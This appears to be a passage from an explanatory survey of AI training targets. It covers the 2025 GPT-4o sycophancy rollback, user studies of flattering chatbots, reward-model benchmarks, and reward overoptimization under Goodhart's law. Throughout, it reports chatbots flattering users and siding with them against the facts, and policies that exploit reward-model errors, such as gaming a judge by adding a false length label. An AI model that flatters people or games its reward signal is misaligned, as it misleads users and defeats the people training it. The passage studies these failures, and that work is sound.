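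The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those that didn't express hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but the rule against hostility came from the researchers, not from the users' ratings.

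The audit is better evidence about the target than about lasting harm. It covers one short period, and Milli and colleagues note that experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their political opponents.

### Ratings that reward flattery

A thumbs-up looks like better evidence of what a user wants than a click, because the user has stopped to judge the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model's answers during training. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

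The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

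OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse. No published experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Still, the company released the update mainly because trial users approved of it, and a more accurate forecast of their approval would only have strengthened the case for release.

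Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often chatbots flatter people and how flattery affects them. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

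The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Across this and two related experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

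Nobody knows who was in the right in those 800 conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The related experiments avoid this problem by asking participants to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and flattery had larger effects in those experiments. However, the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, so participants may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery.

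In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot without labels, then choose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the flattering version. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

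In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal problems with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (averages of 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and they found no difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people. So the evidence that flattery does lasting harm is weaker than the evidence that people like it.

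People can also be more satisfied with a less reliable model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and tested how well it kept to true answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged them. It ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct when told to put accuracy first, and 8.7 per cent when told to put agreement first. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the different versions, they were more satisfied with the agreeable version than with the accurate one, so a perfect predictor of satisfaction would have ranked the agreeable version higher.

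The accuracy test and the conversations used different questions, so this doesn't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. Participants may also have disliked the accurate version's tone. More flattery didn't always raise ratings either. Participants rated the most agreeable version no better than the model with no special instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic.

### Whether to overrule people's choices

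None of these results shows that developers know what is good for their users. Adults are entitled to watch quarrels at midnight or to want comfort after a row with a friend. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines how users discussed sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9 per cent of the discussions raised serious concerns, but some users defended the chatbot's validation as a legitimate therapeutic technique. A developer who withheld that validation for these users' own good would be paternalistically overriding their choices.

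The developer would also need another target, which someone would have to choose. A survey requires deciding what to ask, a target based on reflection requires deciding how long people should reflect and what they should know, and a target based on welfare requires a theory of what makes a life go well. Clicks and ratings at least come from the users.

This defence works best when people know what they want, soon find out whether they got it, and bear the consequences themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference satisfaction as a general goal for AI but accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort.

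The defence is weaker when the system influences the choice. The company has already decided to count clicks instead of survey answers and to play the next clip automatically, so keeping the current target is no more neutral than changing it. Helping people do what they want on reflection is also not paternalistic. A host who moves the chips at a guest's request respects the guest's wishes, and an app can do the same by letting people turn off automatic play. But such settings may not be enough, since most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose flattery after trying the alternatives.

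Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as they learn, reflect or get used to what is available. A model therefore has no fixed preferences to predict. Suppose a site recommends content that provokes outrage until a viewer comes to want it. The site's predictions become more accurate and the viewer gets what they now want, but neither shows that the change in preference was good for the viewer.

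One remedy is to predict what people would want if they were better informed. This would help with the student's mistake about sleep, but not when someone's values change, as when an ambitious lawyer comes to care more about family than work. The lawyer's later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so asking what an informed person would want does not settle which to satisfy.

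Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by standards suited to its role. A general-purpose chatbot would be judged against the ideal of a good assistant, one that is open about not knowing exactly what someone values, helps with hard choices without making them, does not manipulate people, and may refuse to harm others. If a user has just had an argument, the assistant could explain how the other person might see things and let the user decide whether to apologise, which respects the user's choice without making their approval the goal.

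They argue that much AI training already works this way, although developers describe it differently. When a company asks raters which answer is more truthful, it wants them to judge the answers against a standard, not report which they would enjoy. This changes what the ratings measure, so raters can be wrong. A rater who prefers a confident false answer has misjudged its truthfulness, and a fact-checker can show this.

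A defender of preferences can still ask who writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on it. This is fairer than leaving it to the developer, but they may not reach agreement.

### When raters disagree

If two raters disagree because one misread the question, collecting more ratings should bring the average closer to the right answer. But if one likes blunt replies and the other likes gentle ones, there may be no right answer, and a tone halfway between the two might please neither.

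Developers usually pool the ratings anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. If every rater compares every pair, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 60 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. B therefore ranks first, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B.

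If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. Even if a model predicted the pooled scores perfectly, whether A or B counts as the answer people prefer would still depend on whether the developer included C, which nobody ranked first.

Where people differ only in taste, a developer can avoid pooling their choices by predicting each user's separately. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". In the three-way choice between chatbots, 45.4 per cent of people did not pick the flattering one. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice than those who picked the flattering one were. Separate predictions would suit people who did not pick flattery better than the majority's choice would, but would also give everyone else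 more flattery.

Separate predictions don't help when an answer affects people other than the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and they may be right about what they would enjoy, but counting their answers leaves out the writers' claims. Similarly, if most people rating harm overlook antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's ratings will probably miss them too.

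A developer could give copyright holders a veto, recruit raters from the groups most exposed to a harm, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Each rule would create a different target, and choosing between them requires a view about whose objections should count. The people most exposed to a harm also tend to know more about its effects, which can be a factual reason to favour them.

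## Reward models: what ranking accuracy shows

A chatbot produces tens of thousands of answers in even a small training run. People cannot rate them all, so developers use a reward model to predict the ratings. Even if people's ratings capture what they want, a reward model that predicts those ratings accurately may work poorly for training.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers fit a reward model to a limited set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, the answer a rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer y and outputs a number, r(x, y). To turn two such numbers into a prediction about the rater, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

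P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 82 per cent. This calculation uses the earlier formula for people who usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, with the score in place of the option's value and β set to 1.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is

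log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the second. The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change any prediction. A higher score on one question than on another therefore means little.

Developers use the scores either to select answers or to train a model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same. In training, developers use the scores to change the language model, which researchers call the policy. Policy gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO, have the policy answer a question several times, score the answers with the reward model, and make those with above-average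 scores more likely and the rest less likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on which response scores higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results

The most widely used test set, RewardBench, pairs a good answer with a bad one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent on those. About 70 per cent are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, maths, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

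Most of the benchmark's labels come from checking whether answers are correct, because the researchers considered pairwise preferences too subjective a standard. For instance, a program checks whether an answer avoids the letter u, and the researchers inspected every maths answer by hand. For questions such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that strongly favoured "red" over "green" could train a chatbot to say "red" every time.

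Malik's team also tested the benchmark's criterion validity, which is whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. The scores did predict usefulness for best-of-N sampling. The team had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, then had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how good their chosen answers were.

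Benchmark scores tracked training results much less closely. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models on a policy that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, near 60. But some of the top scorers hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for training but not sufficient. They advise developers to build their own reward model using a top scorer's recipe, instead of using the top scorer as it is.

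*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had similarly found that ranking accuracy was more closely related to results in best-of-N sampling than in PPO. It also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because that method depends only on which answer scores highest. Training a language model with the reward model also depends on how far apart the scores are.

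### Why training with an accurate reward model can be slow

Suppose a policy gives one good answer about half the time, one bad answer about half the time, and almost never gives any other. Reward model A ranks every possible pair of answers correctly, but scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49. Reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but puts most of the rare answers in the wrong order. The policy improves much faster with B, even though B's ranking accuracy over all possible pairs may be very low.

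In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Policy gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and V is the average score of the policy's answers. Here V is 0.5 with either reward model. The good answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with B, which is 40 times as fast.

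Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the average squared distance between V and the scores of the policy's answers. It is 0.0001 for A and 0.16 for B. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

variance^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the limit tenfold. Multiplying all of A's scores by 40 would remove its disadvantage, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance because it distinguishes mainly between answers that the policy rarely gives.

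The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. The policy improved more slowly with the sixth than with the less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which was designed to be accurate but produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

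Measured accuracy also depended on whose answers the reward models ranked. The reward model trained only on the policy's answers ranked 66 per cent of pairs correctly when the policy had written them, and 63 per cent when they came from an existing data set. The reward model trained only on the existing data set ranked 59 and 76 per cent correctly. The second would score higher on a benchmark built from other models' answers, although it was worse at ranking the answers it would have to score in training. Reward models like the second improved the policy little and tended to lead it to exploit their mistakes.

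High variance is not enough either. The researchers also trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every language model, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true gains. The reward model that did produce them differed from one language model to another.

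### When a wrong score helps

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do no damage in training and a few speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for logits to sort errors by their effect on the true reward.

| Error in the reward model | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the bad answer |
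| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer the policy hardly ever gives has the wrong score | Benign |
| An answer has the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best answer sooner |

The benign cases follow from the formula. If π(y) is tiny, the logit barely moves, whatever the score. If r(y) is below V, the answer generally loses probability, and a slightly wrong score makes little difference.

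The beneficial case is more surprising. In the paper's example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and every other answer −1. Suppose the policy starts out giving the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 30 per cent, and spreads the other 69 per cent over many bad ones. The average true reward is then −0.44. With a perfect reward model, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, while the mediocre answer's rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the best answer at first becomes less likely. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the scores of its answers hardly vary and training almost stops.

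If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. Only the best answer scores above that average, so the best answer's probability rises from the start. Training reaches the best answer sooner with this reward model, even though it gives mediocre and terrible answers the same score.

Shang and colleagues prove that the perfect reward model's delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and a policy that can change the probability of one answer without directly affecting similar ones. The second condition matters because, without it, a mediocre answer that resembles the best one need not hold the policy back.

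The same thing can happen in a real language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. Half credit didn't cause this problem when the model initially followed the two about equally often, and other research has found that partial credit helps when a model almost never gets everything right.

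Shang's team then designed a version of ranking accuracy that ignores some mistakes that are unlikely to do harm. Harm-aware accuracy counts a ranking as correct if every rejected answer scores below the preferred answer or below V, the average score of the policy's own answers. Suppose V is 0.4, and a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.2. This ranking is an error under ordinary ranking accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would usually make both answers less likely. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, the ranking would be an error by either measure. Since V depends on the policy, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

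To compare the two measures, the researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models, running each combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for both measures and was sometimes negative, so choosing the most accurate reward model is an unreliable way to get the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the gains than accuracy on the training prompts.

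This experiment again used ArmoRM as the ground truth, both to label the data for measuring accuracy and to score the gains. Disagreement among human raters therefore cannot explain the weak correlation, though it remains unknown which of the trained policies people would have liked best. The researchers found similar trends when they used a different reward model as the ground truth and when they had a GPT model compare the policies' answers, but these standards are also models.

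### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so researchers can check whether a correct verdict has a sound basis. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared this task with solving maths problems and found that models frequently pick the better answer for flawed reasons, but very rarely reach a correct maths solution through invalid steps. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, far more often than guessing the solution to a maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers.

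*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for "Tips". Experts preferred the response that named the product and kept to the limit, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four reasons and pointed out that the other response was too long and left out the name. o3-mini's explanation included none of the experts' reasons. It cited the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. A policy trained with such a judge could raise its score by adding the label to advertisements of any length.

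Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the share of experts' reasons that a judge identified fell from 25 to 21 per cent after this training. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. A judge rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts identified 37 per cent of the experts' reasons. The policy trained with that judge scored 69 on a test of creative writing, compared with 62 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On a test of difficult prompts, the scores were 21 and 19, with overlapping margins of error.

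*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differs by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy with each judge, the judges' scores rose steadily in both cases. On outside tests, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers also measured "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference explanation. On the three benchmarks it was 59, 37 and 62 per cent for RRM-32B, and 40, 20 and 37 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

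Because the two judges also differ in size and training, comparing them doesn't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. The measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which Lai and colleagues used to prepare the reference explanations and determine which reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of all the models tested. Lai and colleagues checked its matching decisions against human annotators, but they may still have partly measured resemblance to Gemini.

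Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a sound reason can differ from the reference, and that a reason resembling the reference can rest on a false claim. Their alternative checks whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the explanation covers the important differences, and whether the claims add up to the verdict. A judge trained this way scored 76.2 on the RM-Bench benchmark, while one trained on the same data only to reach correct verdicts scored 73.5. None of these methods can establish that the written reasons produced the verdict, since a model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards.

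### Testing the trained policy

The most direct way to validate a reward model for training is to train a policy with it and examine the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as expensive and noisy, because the result also depends on the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. It may also miss errors, because if human approval is used both to fit the reward model and to judge the policy, raters' preference for flattery can distort both.

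Maths avoids this last problem because researchers can mark the policy's answers against a key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested their company FuturixAI's reward model, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B several times, changing only the source of the rewards. Its accuracy on 500 problems rose from 72.2 per cent to 76.8 per cent with the reward model, 76.9 per cent with the answer key and about 72.9 per cent with random rewards. The random run was necessary because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards carry no information.

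The researchers then repeated the training using only problems that the original model mostly got wrong. This time their reward model also gave partial credit for the steps before an answer's first likely error. The policy reached 74.1 per cent with their reward model and 75.3 per cent with the key, a difference too small to be conclusive. But the reward model was overconfident on these harder problems. It gave the policy's answers an average 28 per cent chance of being right, when only 17 per cent were.

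In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, a task with no answer key. They used some judges that reasoned before deciding and others that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight settings. Among the reasoning judges, a version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

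Quality here means the rating of a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. That judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have been biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won 42, too close to half to show which side wrote better stories. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line, which few readers would call good writing, however highly the larger judge rated it.

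Benchmark designers have begun to use such experiments to check their own rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models meant to follow individual users' preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with the quality of the answers a language model gives when each is used for best-of-N sampling and PPO. It uses the same small language model throughout, so differences in the results come from the reward models.

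A ranking score can support the claim that a reward model suits a particular policy, set of prompts and way of using the scores. The correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2, for example, is good evidence about choosing the best of 16 answers from one language model on familiar kinds of tasks. A developer who wants to train a different model with PPO needs to know how accurately the reward model ranks that model's own answers to the training prompts, and how far apart their scores are. A trial run with PPO would be better evidence. Even this evidence can go out of date during training, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

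## Overoptimization: what happens when a system is trained against its proxy

A developer measures a reward model's accuracy on held-out answers, then uses the model to train a policy that will write different ones. Suppose that longer answers usually won the raters' comparisons because they left less out, and that hardly any answer ran past 300 words. A reward model that has learned to favour length will predict those ratings well. Training then pushes the policy towards 500 words, then 1,000, and eventually the extra words are padding, so the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. The held-out test couldn't have revealed this, because it contained almost no answers of that length.

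Overoptimization is training or selecting against a proxy after the construct it stands for has stopped improving. The developer changes the data by using the model, as a bank does when its forecasts push borrowers into default. But training also searches for whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because the proxy is wrong.

How far this search can go depends on the optimization method. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks from N answers that the language model wrote, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was without the selection. If one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, at most 16 in 10,000 answers chosen by best-of-16 will have it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can reward the flaw until nearly every answer has it. This may be one reason Malik's team found that benchmark scores predicted results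 better for best-of-16 than for PPO.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

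| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors in it | A basketball team drafts the tallest players, who are not the best ones |
| Extremal | Optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal | Answers improve up to 300 words, so the policy writes 1,000 |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks, but they know no more than before |
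| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the proxy | A government pays for dead cobras, so people breed them |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the cobra story may be a legend.

The regressional variant is impossible to avoid with an imperfect proxy, but it is often mild. Let X be the true reward and let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, then

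E[X | proxy = x] = x × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The score is too high, but an answer that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why answers get worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error, where very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the highest scores.

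### Where true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the policies with both the proxy and gold models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

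They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the policy stops giving answers that made up half its output and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With d as the square root of KL, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

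best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how much the policy gains from optimization at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Both depend on the reward model. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which true reward peaks:

best-of-N: d = α / 2β

reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1).

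Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The peak is then at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. For this method, KL equals log N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of answers sampled, so the peak comes at about 147 answers.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
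| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

With these coefficients, a developer who sampled 24 million answers and kept the highest-scoring one would do no better than if they had taken the first. For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. True reward then peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4) and falls back to zero when d is 7.39 (a KL divergence of 55).

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still fitted. Larger reward models and more labelled comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The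 researchers attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

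In 2022, Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with equal error on held-out data would withstand optimization equally well, and they found weak evidence for this. A later experiment by Lai's team gives more reason to doubt it. The team trained the same policy separately with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. The policy improved with one judge but collapsed with the other.

The experiment also leaves out human rating error. It treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, whereas human raters can prefer a worse answer. In real training, answers could therefore stop improving before their ratings do. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn against extending the curves to systems that can.

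### What low error can guarantee

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of answers on which the developer measures the error. Scale R so that the worst possible policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. The regret of a policy is then the amount by which its true reward falls short of 1. Suppose the reward model has an average error of at most ε:

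E[|R̂(y) − R(y)|] ≤ ε, where y is drawn from D.

If the distribution D covers everything the policy could do, then for any level of regret L, a small enough error limit ε guarantees that a policy optimal for the reward model R̂ has regret below L. But for any fixed ε above zero, there are distributions D under which a reward model can meet the error limit and still produce a policy with high regret.

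Both results are easy to see with a single question. Suppose every possible answer makes up at least a share δ of D. The policy picks the answer ŷ with the highest learned reward instead of the truly best answer y*. It can make this mistake only if the reward model underrates y*, overrates ŷ, or both, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Since each answer has a weight of at least δ in the average,

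regret ≤ ε / δ.

If there are ten possible answers, each making up at least 5 per cent of the test data, an average error of 0.01 limits regret to 0.2. But a chatbot can give so many answers that most have almost no chance of appearing in any test. If that minimum share, δ, is one in a million, limiting regret to 0.1 requires an average error below one in ten million.

Suppose one terrible answer makes up 0.5 per cent of D. A reward model that is right about everything else but scores this answer 1.1 instead of 0 has an average error of only 0.0055 and ranks about 99 per cent of random pairs correctly. A policy trained until it maximizes the score will give the terrible answer every time, with a regret of 1. Shang and colleagues showed that errors on rare answers are often harmless because training may never reach those answers, but Fluri and colleagues consider the worst case, in which training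 does reach them.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains how one of these problems arises by treating the proxy reward as true reward plus error. It shows that a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme errors are relatively common.

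Suppose the chance that the initial policy's answer scores above t is 1/t², because the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. A score above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average score rises by about 10 or more, since 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, and 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, for any average score, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. They do not claim that training always finds such a policy.

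If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded, relaxing the penalty can raise true reward without limit. To see whether light or heavy tails are more realistic, the researchers examined the scores that two public reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would have raised a policy's average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

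The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality is harder to defend. If the model overrates confident answers, for instance, its errors depend on how confident an answer sounds, which may also affect how good the answer is. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

The correlation between proxy and true reward can also be high only for the kind of answers that some existing policy gives. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into a definition of reward hacking. The proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy had. If r is the correlation under the reference policy, and gains are in standard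 deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

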